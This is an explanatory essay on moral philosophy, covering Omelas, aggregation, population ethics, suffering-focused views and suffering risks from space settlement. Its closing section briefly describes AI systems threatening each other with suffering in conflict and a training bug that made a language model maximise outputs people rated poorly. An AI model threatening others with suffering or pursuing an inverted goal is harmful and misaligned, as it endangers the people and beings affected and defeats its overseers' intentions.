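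Abolition proves that an ancient, profitable and widely accepted practice can end within about a century, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such practices end. Suppose slavery had a 90% chance of ending by now if wealth and reflection usually correct great wrongs, and a 30% chance if they do not. If we initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, abolition should raise our confidence that wealth and reflection usually correct great wrongs from 50% to 75%. This is real evidence, but luck could well explain a single case.

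The moral mistakes we remember are also a biased sample. We know that slavery was wrong because abolitionists won the argument. If a society never corrects a wrong, its members may not recognise it as one, and so would leave it off a list of past mistakes. Such a list will therefore make societies look better at correcting their moral mistakes than they are.

A reversal also may not last. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. France did not abolish it for good until 1848.

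Farmed animals are also in a weaker position than enslaved people were. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789 and campaigned against the slave trade, and the rebels in Haiti defeated a French army. Farmed animals can't argue their case or win a war, so they depend entirely on people who gain nothing from helping them.

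## Omelas: a happy city that depends on one suffering child

*The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a short story by the American writer Ursula K. Le Guin, describes a city whose happiness depends on the suffering of one child. Omelas has no king, soldiers, slaves or secret police, and its people are intelligent adults who live very well. They all know about the child's suffering and many have gone to look at it, whereas most people who eat factory-farmed meat never see how the animals live.

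A child of nearly ten sits naked in its own excrement in a locked cellar room in Omelas. It lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and it can remember sunlight and its mother's voice. The city's harvests, its friendships and the health of every other child depend on this child's misery. If anyone cleaned, fed and comforted it, the city's prosperity would end that day, and even one kind word would break the terms. Adults usually explain the arrangement to their children between the ages of eight and twelve. Most citizens are horrified at first and later accept it. A few walk out of the city by themselves and never come back.

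Le Guin said that a remark by the philosopher William James prompted the story. In 1891, James imagined that millions of people could be happy for ever if "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lived in lonely torment. He thought we would immediately feel that accepting such a bargain was hideous. Dostoevsky had described a similar bargain in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), where Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make all of humanity happy. Alyosha says he would not. Le Guin had read the novel but said she had forgotten this passage when she wrote her story.

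Some readers think the story is less about utilitarianism than about our disbelief in happiness. Le Guin spends more than half of it on a summer festival, and complains that we have a habit of considering happiness "as something rather stupid". She asks whether the reader believes in the city, assumes the answer is no, and only then introduces the child. Afterwards she asks whether the citizens are now "more credible". This reading explains why she never says how the child's misery produces good harvests. It doesn't explain the ending or what she borrowed from James, but a story can be about both. The reading is also a useful warning for anyone judging imagined futures, because the feeling that a very happy society must be hiding a victim is not evidence that it is hiding one.

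### Better, permissible, enjoyable

People who argue about Omelas are often answering different questions, one of which is whether it is better than an ordinary city. If both have 10,000 inhabitants, the ordinary city probably has more than one child who is beaten or starved, as well as adults in unbearable pain. Even someone who cared only about severe suffering might therefore prefer Omelas. Many people who would reject the bargain live in cities that are worse by this standard.

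Someone has to keep the child locked up, which raises the separate question of whether anyone may do so. The philosopher Spencer Case, in *Ursula Le Guin’s “The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas”*, notes that Kant would condemn the bargain for treating the child as a mere instrument. Case then asks why it seems acceptable to distribute a vaccine that will predictably harm a few people, or to conscript soldiers for a just war. The vaccine is easier to distinguish from Omelas, because the harmful reactions protect no one and the programme would work better without them, whereas the child's misery produces the city's benefits. Conscription is harder to distinguish because the army does use the soldiers, though it doesn't need them to suffer.

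A third question is whether a citizen may enjoy the city. The people who walk away don't help the child, and Case suggests this may make them as complicit as those who stay. But those who leave might think happiness that depends on a child's suffering is not worth having, or be unable to feel it. A citizen could consistently believe that freeing the child would be a disaster and still refuse to benefit from the arrangement.

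To tell whether suffering causes a society's gains or only accompanies them, one can ask which gains would remain if the suffering stopped. In Omelas, none would. In industrial farming they would remain, because cheap eggs depend on crowding hens together, and crowded hens that felt no distress would lay just as cheaply. The writer Brian Tomasik has compared space settlement to Omelas, though much of the suffering on other planets might only accompany the gains. When suffering only accompanies the gains, a society can in principle keep the gains without the suffering, and those who defend the suffering as necessary for them are mistaken.

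### Scanlon's transmitter room

Omelas combines a problem about numbers with a problem about using people. An example in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) raises only the first. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must stop broadcasting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If it waits an hour for the match to end, his injuries will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Nobody is using Jones, since his pain doesn't help anyone watch football. Scanlon thinks the station must free him immediately, however many people are watching.

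Full aggregation adds up the viewers' disappointment. If Jones's hour of pain is 10,000 times as bad as one viewer's disappointment, the station should wait once it has more than 10,000 viewers. With no aggregation, we compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. His is far stronger than any of theirs, so the station should not wait.

Refusing to aggregate is less attractive when the individual harms are similar. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines that one man, David, needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek argues that saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but that there is nobody for whom five deaths are worse than one. Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* that some philosophers would therefore give each side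 a 50% chance of being saved. Scanlon thinks we should save the five, because David's claim balances the claim of one of them and the claims of the other four break the tie.

Partial aggregation lets claims add up only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Frances Kamm, who developed an early version, argues that if we can save only one of two people, we shouldn't choose one because saving that person would also cure a stranger's sore throat, since letting this decide who lives would disrespect the person who dies.

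Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a way to tell which claims are strong enough to count against a stronger one. Each of us may give our own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point. A person may refuse to become paralysed in all four limbs to save a stranger's life, so a claim to avoid paralysis can count against a claim to avoid death. But it would be wrong for a viewer to refuse to miss 15 minutes of football to spare Jones an hour of electric shocks, so the viewers' claims don't count against his, however many viewers there are.

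| Choice | Full aggregation | No aggregation | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life or five lives | Save the five | Toss a coin (Taurek), or let the extra four decide (Scanlon) | Save the five |
| One life or ten people from paralysis | Save the ten, if paralysis is more than a tenth as bad as death | Save the one | Save the ten |
| Jones's pain or the enjoyment of 100 million viewers | Wait for the match to end | Free Jones | Free Jones |

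None of these views settles what to do about Omelas until we know what would happen to the city if somebody freed the child. If its people would become only as happy as we are, partial aggregation supports freeing the child. But Le Guin says that the harvest and the health of the city's children also depend on the child's misery. If thousands would starve, their claims are comparable to the child's, and partial aggregation could support keeping the door locked. A person who thinks it would still be wrong to keep the door locked must be objecting to using the child, rather than to adding up people's claims.

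### Can many small harms outweigh a large one?

The objection that nobody experiences the total is called the separateness of persons, and both John Rawls and Robert Nozick used it. A patient can reasonably accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later because the same person gets the benefit, but Jones gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. However, nobody experiences five deaths together either, and most people would save the five. So the argument supports Taurek at least as well as it supports partial aggregation. A defender of full aggregation can also reply that each viewer's loss matters a little, so more losses matter more, even though nobody suffers them all.

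Chains of small steps pose a more serious problem for partial aggregation. One person being in agony seems less bad than two people suffering something 10% less severe, which seems less bad than four people suffering something another 10% less severe, and so on. After 44 steps, about 18 trillion people each suffer a harm only about 1% as severe as the first. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, as "taller than" is, the last situation is worse than the first. With more steps, the same argument implies that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's agony.

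Supporters of partial aggregation can accept that the last situation is worse but deny that we should prevent it instead of helping the person in agony. They then have to accept that what we ought to do depends on which options are available. We should help the second group rather than the first when those are the only options, and similarly at each later step, but we should help the first group rather than the last. If all the groups need help at once, these pairwise verdicts form a cycle, and the theory needs a further rule. This is a real drawback, but anyone who rejects partial aggregation because of it must let Jones suffer if enough people are watching.

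### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi argued for full aggregation by imagining a person who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of being anyone in the one they choose. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the society with the highest average well-being. If the societies have the same population size, this is also the one with the highest total.

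Suppose Omelas has 10,000 people. The child's life is worth −1,000, and the other 9,999 lives are worth +9 each. In an ordinary city of the same size, every life is worth +5. The expected value of a random life in Omelas is (9,999 × 9 − 1,000)/10,000, or about +8.9, so Harsanyi's chooser picks Omelas. The child's life would have to be worse than about −40,000 for the chooser to prefer the ordinary city. In an Omelas of a million people, it would have to be worse than about −4 million.

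Rawls also imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", but he thought they should avoid the worst possible position rather than gamble. They would then reject Omelas, but they would also have to reject any society that made its worst-off member slightly worse off, however much everyone else gained. People do not live this cautiously. About 1 in 8,000 Americans dies on the roads each year, and most Americans still travel by car. Perhaps lifelong torment is so bad that nobody should accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of it, but Harsanyi could account for that by assigning torment a low enough utility.

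A better reply is that the gamble is rational but doesn't justify anything to the child. The child never had a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of a wonderful life, and a gamble that somebody else would have accepted doesn't give the child a reason to put up with the result. Moreno makes a similar distinction between real and imaginary ignorance. If a government decides in advance to send rescuers wherever more people are in danger, and nobody knows where they will be when disaster strikes, the policy improves each person's chances. Everyone can support it without thinking that numbers matter in themselves. This justification is much weaker once the disaster has happened, or if some people could never have been in the larger group. People alive today are in that position because we already know that we are not among the future generations, so a policy of always favouring the larger number would never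 be in our interest.

### Small risks of death

Norcross (1997) points out in *Comparing Harms* that lower speed limits would save lives, yet most of us don't think we must have them, even though the inconvenience to each driver would be small. Suppose that a billion people with headaches each drive to a pharmacy, with a one in a billion chance of dying on the way. Each trip is reasonable, but on average one person dies so that the rest can get rid of their headaches.

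Unlike Jones, those drivers take the risk for their own benefit. But we also accept small risks to people who gain nothing. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a new flight path that saves many passengers time but crosses an island with one inhabitant, with a tiny chance that a plane will fall on her. If her possible death counted as heavily as a certain death, no amount of convenience could justify the route, and almost no air travel would be permissible. A view that limits aggregation must therefore discount a complaint according to how unlikely the harm is.

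A person's complaint against a decision can be judged by prospects or by outcomes. Judged by prospects, it depends on how much the decision changes that person's chances beforehand. Judged by outcomes, it depends on what happens to whoever is harmed, even if nobody can say in advance who that will be. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, compares the two with a case about five doses of medicine. Bernard is ill and will die without all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the fatal disease unless each gets one dose as a vaccine. Judged by prospects, Bernard has by far the strongest complaint, since he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one in five chance. Judged by outcomes, the complaints are equal, since one person dies either way.

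The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects with another example. A million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine. The first vaccine works for 99% of them, and nobody can predict which 10,000 will die. The second protects everyone from the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a known gene, so the doctors would know exactly whom they were about to kill. The number of deaths is the same, but most people would choose the first vaccine, which gives every child a 99% chance of living.

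### Why people in the far future have weak claims

These distinctions matter for strong longtermism, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend. They claim that in many decisions, the best option is among those with the best expected effects on the far future, and that we ought to choose it. Because so many people could live then, even a tiny improvement in their chances can bring more total expected benefit than anything we could do for people alive now.

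Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, gives two cases to show how much the argument for strong longtermism relies on adding up benefits across people. Lisa has a million dollars for medical care. She can save one person's life, or start a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. The foundation's benefits are reliable but small, so they can outweigh a death only if small benefits add up without limit. Sarah can give the same amount in cash to about a thousand very poor households, or fund AI research with a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. The possible benefits of the research are large, but each future person's chance of getting one is tiny.

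Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral restrictions give way when the stakes are high enough. For example, we may lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen replies that each of those ten people has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. The principle looks much worse if the high stakes are a vast number of broken fingernails and preventing them requires one death. Preventing extinction may have the same structure as Lisa's foundation. If coming into existence is a benefit at all, it is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so humanity's survival would provide a huge number of moderate benefits.

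A weak point in Heikkinen's treatment of Sarah's choice is the assumption that the AI research has a higher expected value than the cash, but not overwhelmingly higher. Heikkinen needs this assumption because Frick doesn't think that individual claims are all that matters, since that would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified people to save one known person. Longtermists usually say that the difference is overwhelming. If they are right, a mixed view like Frick's might also favor the research.

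Curran examines one such choice more closely. A philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with about ten for the treatment.

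Curran first judges the choice by prospects. The treatment gives each patient an almost 100% better chance of survival, while the research improves each citizen's chance by one in two million. Without aggregation, the patients clearly win. With partial aggregation, the answer depends on whether the citizens' 100 million tiny claims are strong enough to count. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road and has a very small chance of being hit by a car if he crosses. He would be wrong to refuse to cross. By Voorhoeve's test, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is therefore too weak to compete with a claim to avoid near-certain death.

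A catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so in no possible outcome do exactly 50 people die. Judging by outcomes therefore doesn't favour the research on the grounds that it would save 50 people whose names we don't yet know, as it would if each citizen faced a separate risk. Moreno illustrates the difference with a group of 1,000 people whose chances of survival we can each improve by one in a thousand. If they have a disease that strikes each of them independently, we have about a 63% chance of saving at least one person. If they are all on the same ship, which either sinks or does not, the chance is 0.1%.

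In Curran's case, the donation has only a one in two million chance of preventing any deaths. She lists 100 million possible complaints of death and reduces each to one two-millionth of its full strength. Each reduced complaint is weaker than a patient's complaint. She thinks the reduced complaints should not be added together either, because the philanthropist could not honestly tell the patients that they must die so that others can live, when the donation would almost certainly save nobody.

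Even if the danger were 20% and the donation lowered it by one in two million, each citizen's claim would be just as weak, unless people who expect to be badly off deserve extra priority. The strength of a claim depends on how much difference an action makes, so Curran exempts actions with reliable effects, such as leaving money in trust. Moreno reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that the worst-off person who will ever live is probably in the future, because most people are, but that our help is unlikely to reach that person. A view without aggregation would then focus on the near or medium term, where we have more influence.

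### How longtermists can reply

Longtermists could give up the claim about obligation and say only that helping the far future is the best thing one can do. Heikkinen thinks this isn't enough, because if partial aggregation is right, it may be wrong to choose the best outcome, just as it would be wrong to leave Jones in pain for the sake of the viewers.

Greaves and MacAskill also point to cases where we seem obliged to act although the expected benefit to any other person is tiny, such as voting or fighting in the Second World War. Heikkinen answers that partial aggregation does not ignore small benefits altogether. On this view, you may have a duty to vote, but not if it means leaving somebody to die on the way to the polling station.

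Protection against natural disasters is a harder case for Curran's view. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people would think the government should choose that. But each citizen has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of benefiting, and their risks are not independent, so Curran's reasoning appears to favour saving Donald.

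She replies that we can justify a whole programme of disaster protection even if no single project is likely to save anyone. If governments protected 2,000 such cities from separate volcanoes, they would have about a 63% chance of saving at least one. But longtermists can group actions too. Suppose that all the world's work on AI safety reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Each donation makes almost no difference, but the whole programme has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A person is surely allowed to refuse a 1 in 20 risk of death to save a stranger, so these claims would count by Voorhoeve's test. Curran could say that disaster programmes are different because we expect them to save lives, whereas a programme with a 1 in 20 chance of success will probably save nobody. Still, the verdict depends on whether we evaluate one donation or the whole effort, and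 it isn't obvious which to choose.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against partial aggregation rather than try to satisfy it, because almost all their projects offer either small benefits or tiny chances of large ones. Curran takes seriously the possibility that no consistent theory can both protect the one person in cases like Jones's and permit us to work on catastrophic risks.

Lock-in could make some long-term actions much more reliable. Suppose someone drafting a machine-enforced constitution can delete a clause that would keep a class of beings in misery for a million years. Deleting it would have an enormous and nearly certain effect, so the victims would have very strong claims on any of these views. A donor today who hopes to influence who drafts such a constitution, if anyone ever does, is much less likely to make a difference.

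### A victim nobody can identify yet

Future victims may seem to have only weak claims because we don't know who they will be, because the harm may never happen, or because we can do little to prevent it. These reasons are easy to confuse. Heikkinen raises the possibility that even preventing a future of intense suffering would give each possible person only a statistical benefit, so judging by each person's prospects would give prevention little weight.

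To isolate the effect of not knowing who the victims are, suppose that planners are certain to found a colony of 1,000 people and have full control over its laws. Under one plan, a lottery at birth gives the same mix of lives as in the civilisation with the suffering class, with 990 worth +10 and ten worth −100. Under the other, everyone has a life worth +8. Before the lottery, each colonist's expected value under the first plan is +8.9, which is also the plan's average. If the plans are judged by these prospects, everyone is better off with the suffering class and nobody can complain. The same conclusion follows from Harsanyi's approach and the total view, but many people reject aggregation specifically to avoid it.

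Judging by outcomes favors the second plan instead. Ten people will each lose 108 under the first plan, while the others will each lose only 2 under the second. The ten have far stronger complaints, even though nobody knows who they are. I think this is a good reason not to judge by prospects alone when the possible harm is extreme. Judging by prospects would protect the victims only if the planners could already tell who was likely to be among them, as with the children who carried the gene.

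If the planners had only a one in two million chance of changing the law, the victims' claims would be weak even when judged by outcomes. Greater severity would strengthen those claims, but not necessarily enough to make up for the low odds. A fate 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary death would still count for only 1/2,000 as much as a certain death. The claims are discounted because the planners have so little influence, and the same discount would apply to a living person whose name they knew.

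Judging by prospects also gives a different answer once the lottery has taken place. A child in the suffering class is then certain to suffer and has a very strong claim to release. A society that could still change its laws might start the lottery and soon feel obliged to end it. If the founders had locked in the law, nobody could act on the child's claim once it became strong.

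## A mostly happy galaxy with a suffering minority

Suppose a civilisation fills its galaxy with 10¹⁵ (a million billion) people. We score each life by its well-being, and a life that scores below 0 is not worth living. Almost everyone's life scores +50, but one person in a million, or a billion people in all, has a life that scores −1,000. Their suffering benefits nobody, so we can ask how good or bad the whole outcome is without also asking, as in Omelas, whether anyone may be sacrificed for others.

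On the total view, the happy majority contributes about 5 × 10¹⁶, and the suffering minority subtracts 10⁹ × 1,000 = 10¹², or one part in 50,000. There are 999,999 happy people for every suffering one, so the total turns negative only if each suffering life is worth less than −50 × 999,999, or about −50 million, which is 50,000 times worse than we assumed.

Other theories use other rules. In the table, *w* is one person's well-being.

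| View | Rule | Is the galaxy better than an empty one? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up every *w* | Yes, by about 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Average | Add up every *w* and divide by the number of people | No answer, because an empty galaxy has no average |
| Extra weight for bad lives | Multiply every negative *w* by *k*, then add up | Yes, if *k* is below about 50,000 |
| Priority for the worse off | Add up *g*(*w*), where *g* always rises but rises more slowly as *w* increases | It depends on the shape of *g* |
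| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Add up only the suffering, and prefer less | No |
| Suffering threshold | No number of good lives can outweigh a life at or below some level *T* | No, if −1,000 is at or below *T* |

### Averages and weights

The average well-being in the galaxy is 49.99895. On the average view, it is therefore better than a galaxy where everyone has a life worth +49.99 and nobody suffers. Only proportions matter on this view, so a town of a million people with one tortured resident is exactly as good as the galaxy with a billion tortured residents. If everyone had a life worth −1,000, adding people with lives worth −900 would raise the average, so the new suffering would count as an improvement.

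The average view also makes the value of a new colony depend on how well everyone else in history has lived. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

Giving extra weight to suffering changes little in this galaxy unless the weight, *k*, is enormous. MacAskill estimates that bads count 4 to 10 times as much as goods. A weight in that range could affect whether animal farming outweighs human progress, but *k* would have to be about 50,000 for the suffering in this galaxy to outweigh the happiness.

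The priority view gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. One suitable formula is *g*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*w*/*c*), where a smaller *c* means stronger priority. With *c* = 100, one life at −1,000 counts about 56,000 times as much as one at +50. There are nearly a million happy people for each suffering one, so the galaxy is good. With *c* = 50, the bad life counts about 770 million times as much, and the galaxy is terrible. The verdict changes from good to bad when *c* falls below about 76.

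The idea that the worse off matter more doesn't determine which curve to use. Setting *c* = 50 gives them such strong priority that raising one person from −1,000 to −999 is better than raising a billion people from +50 to +51. Many people will accept this, but it is a much stronger claim than the one most supporters of the priority view start with.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than any given number of excellent lives. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that this holds even if the larger population also includes people who are tortured.

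In one hypothetical galaxy, 10¹⁵ people all have lives worth +50, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁶. In a second, 10¹⁵ people are tortured and have lives worth −1,000, while another 2 × 10¹⁹ people have lives worth +0.1. The tortured people subtract 10¹⁸ and the others add 2 × 10¹⁸, so the total is 10¹⁸, or 20 times that of the first galaxy. On the total view, the second galaxy is therefore better, even though 10¹⁵ of its people are tortured and everyone in the first is happy.

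Any view that multiplies suffering by a fixed *k* has the same problem. So does the priority view, although there the problem may arise only with many more of the barely good lives. The average view avoids it because the average in the second galaxy is only about 0.05.

A less extreme trade is almost as hard to accept. Suppose everyone starts at +50, and a policy would put a billion people at −1,000 while making everyone else slightly happier. Each of the billion would lose 1,050. On the total view, the policy is an improvement if the others gain a little more than 0.001 each.

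A defender of the total view can question our reaction to such large numbers. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord observes that we feel much the same about the suffering of a million people as about that of a billion, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions to compare them. It is reasonable to apply this warning to 2 × 10¹⁹ barely good lives. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* replies that the same doubt applies to the assumption that many small goods must together outweigh a great evil.

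### Views that put suffering first

Negative utilitarians judge outcomes mainly or entirely by the suffering in them. Ord distinguishes four versions:

- In the absolute version, only suffering counts.
- In the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering at all.
- In the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but there is an amount that it can never outweigh.
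- In the weak version, happiness can always outweigh suffering, but at an unfavourable exchange rate.

Ord argues against absolute negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people would have only potatoes to eat and bland background music, but they still would not suffer. An absolute negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened, and a lexical one would bring it about to prevent someone from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

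The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks that this example is persuasive largely because of words like "threat" and "loss". If nobody existed yet and we had to choose between creating blissful people and creating perfectly untroubled people who missed nothing, it would be less obvious that creating the untroubled people was a mistake. This reply is most persuasive when we are choosing whom to create. It is weaker when happy people already exist and want to stay happy, although a version that counts frustrated preferences could explain why they should stay happy.

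Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, defends a family of "minimalist" views, which define a better outcome solely as one with fewer or smaller bads. They reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they give the barely good lives no positive value that could offset the suffering. But if small bads add up, these views have a repugnant conclusion of their own. Suppose that 10¹⁵ blissful people each experience a slight discomfort worth −0.01. The total is −10¹³, which is ten times as bad as a hell where a billion people live at −1,000, so a view that only adds up bads would prefer the hell. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that only some minimalist views imply this, and that those are arguably the least plausible ones. Minimalists can avoid it by denying that any number of slight discomforts can add up to torture, which commits them to a threshold view.

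Ord argues that weak negative utilitarianism has a different problem. To say that suffering matters more than happiness, we need to measure both on one scale, and the obvious scale is how much each contributes to a person's well-being. Suppose everyone in a society wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, the exchange is bad even though it makes every person's life better. This is a strong objection to weighting the good and bad moments within a life differently. It does not affect views that first score each life as a whole and then give extra weight to the worst lives, since on those views anything that makes everyone's life better counts as an improvement.

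### Why one tortured life might outweigh everything

Mogensen derives the threshold view from two claims that many people find plausible, though the view itself can seem like an overreaction to horror. The first claim is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives.

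The derivation also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes do not affect the ranking. Suppose that one tortured life is no worse than a trillion slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives are no worse than two trillion slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which are no worse than ten billion trillion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the first claim. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a trillion, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

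By the second claim, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh all the happy people in the galaxy. One tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so it would outweigh all the happy people too. Formally, there is some level *T* such that for any population *X* and any population *Y* of good lives, *X* is better than *X* + *Y* + one life at *T*. If a life at −1,000 is that bad, the galaxy would be worse than nothing even with only one victim instead of a billion.

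Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and a critic can reject several of the premises. Giving up the assumption that we can always compare two populations only weakens the conclusion, because there is still some larger number of tortured lives that good lives cannot outweigh. If that number is ten billion, the good lives in this galaxy might outweigh its one billion tortured ones, but those in ten such galaxies could not.

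The total view is incompatible with the first claim, since it implies that enough lives just short of worth living are worse than ten billion lives of torture. Many people find this as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion, but Mogensen's derivation gives them a reason to reconsider that reaction.

We could instead reject the second claim and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. One such theory scores each life with two numbers. The first measures deep goods and bads, such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures trivial ones. To compare outcomes, we add up the first numbers and use the sum of the second only to break ties. Slightly bad lives score zero on the first number, so however many there are, they can't outweigh a deeply good one. If the happy people in the galaxy score +1 on the first number and the tortured score −20,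 the sum is almost 10¹⁵, and the galaxy counts as very good again.

Mogensen thinks our reaction to Omelas is mostly about the wrong done to the child, so the story may not support the threshold view as directly as it seems to. If the child lived in a distant country and its suffering did not produce the city's happiness, Mogensen would no longer feel that the happiness was insufficient. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his own intuition would stay the same. Since the suffering in the galaxy also does not contribute to the majority's happiness, the two would probably disagree about the galaxy as well.

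### The empty world

The biggest problem with the threshold view is that it seems to make extinction preferable. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. If each had even a one in a billion chance of a life below the threshold, we should expect 10¹⁹ such lives, and on this view it would be better if nobody else were ever born.

One way to soften this is to set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live such a life, though with 10²⁸ people this requires an almost unimaginable level of suffering. Another is to point out that a theory of what is good doesn't settle what we should do, and we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on adding up lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a similar point about violence, arguing that people who give priority to suffering can also hold values that prohibit destroying the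 world. These replies can explain why it would be wrong to cause extinction, but not why it would be bad if a painless natural disaster caused it.

Ord also argues that a threshold requires a strange jump somewhere, using a chain of small steps like the one critics use against partial aggregation. If each pain from agony down to a pinprick is only finitely many times as bad as the next, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. So if some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, a larger amount can outweigh agony, unless adding happiness eventually stops improving the world.

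Knutsson (2016) criticises Ord's essay for making strong claims without enough caveats or references to published work that challenges them. In a passage the Center quotes, he adds that a supporter of the threshold can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things without calling it "infinitely worse" than anything else. Ord assumes that we can represent badness with ordinary numbers that add up, an assumption his opponents reject.

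Vinding (2020) argues in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* that extreme suffering can have this priority without some of the problems that critics allege. Such a priority might build up gradually. For example, suppose that the badness of one person's pain doubles at each level (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and that each additional person with the same pain adds two-thirds as much badness as the one before. The total badness at any level then stays below three times that of one person's pain, however many people suffer it. Three people at level 1 (total badness about 2.1) outweigh one person at level 2 (badness 2), but no number of people at level 1 can outweigh one person at level 3 (badness 4).

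The model avoids a single dramatic break, but it drops the assumption that the ranking does not depend on unaffected people. Two people at level 2 have a combined badness of about 3.3, which is still worse than any number of people at level 1. The hundredth person at a given level also adds almost no badness, which is an odd result for a theory about the importance of suffering.

Another philosopher, Justin Klocksiem, accepts an abrupt line. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, he draws it between discomfort and genuine pain, and argues that people can notice the difference. This is more natural than a line at an arbitrary intensity, but it gives priority to suffering much milder than torture. If no amount of discomfort can outweigh genuine pain, a toothache could take priority over the discomfort of everyone in the galaxy.

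### Why greater power could mean more suffering

The figure of one sufferer per million people in the galaxy has so far been an assumption. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik thinks that the real proportion would be far higher. He argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider supporting space settlement, and that even people who accept Omelas should have doubts. If Omelas has 10,000 people and one sufferer, the galaxy has a proportion of sufferers 100 times lower, but a billion times as many of them.

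Tomasik argues mainly that more computing power makes it possible to create more minds, and therefore more suffering. Settlers need not be cruel for this to happen. If a small share of minds suffer terribly, a civilisation with a trillion times as many minds will have a trillion times as many victims unless it protects them better. He concedes that a future civilisation could in principle eliminate suffering, but thinks we can never make the risk low enough.

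That last step depends on Tomasik's values. He says extreme suffering takes moral priority over even vast quantities of intense happiness. Suppose expansion leads either to the mostly happy galaxy, worth 5 × 10¹⁶, or to a galaxy in which all 10¹⁵ people live at −1,000, worth −10¹⁸. On the total view, expansion is worthwhile as long as the chance of the bad galaxy is below 1 in 21, but for Tomasik any realistic chance is too high. However, he doesn't think there is an acceptable way to stop technology permanently, since most people would regard both societal collapse and a world government that banned technology as dystopian.

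Researchers call the danger of suffering on this scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, follows David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in defining s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". An s-risk differs from an existential risk because a civilisation could achieve most of its potential while the galaxy still contained most of the suffering that ever occurs.

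Some s-risks are incidental, meaning that the suffering is a side effect of something else. A civilisation might cause suffering by forcing software minds to do the computing it needs, much as slaveholders caused misery because they wanted labour. It might simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals really suffer. Or people who love wilderness might spread wildlife to other planets, along with predation and disease.

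Other s-risks are intentional. Sadists or people bent on revenge might gain control of powerful technology. AI systems might threaten each other with suffering during a conflict, even if none of them values suffering. A mistake in building an AI that cares about suffering could also reverse its goal. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as many of those outputs as possible. An AI that was indifferent to suffering would be less exposed to this error. Making AI follow human values more closely might therefore reduce some s-risks and increase others.

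Suffering could also be natural, if animals live on other planets and nobody helps them. Settlers might reduce this suffering, but they would also gain the power to create more, so DiGiovanni would rather make future settlers more willing to help than encourage settlement itself.

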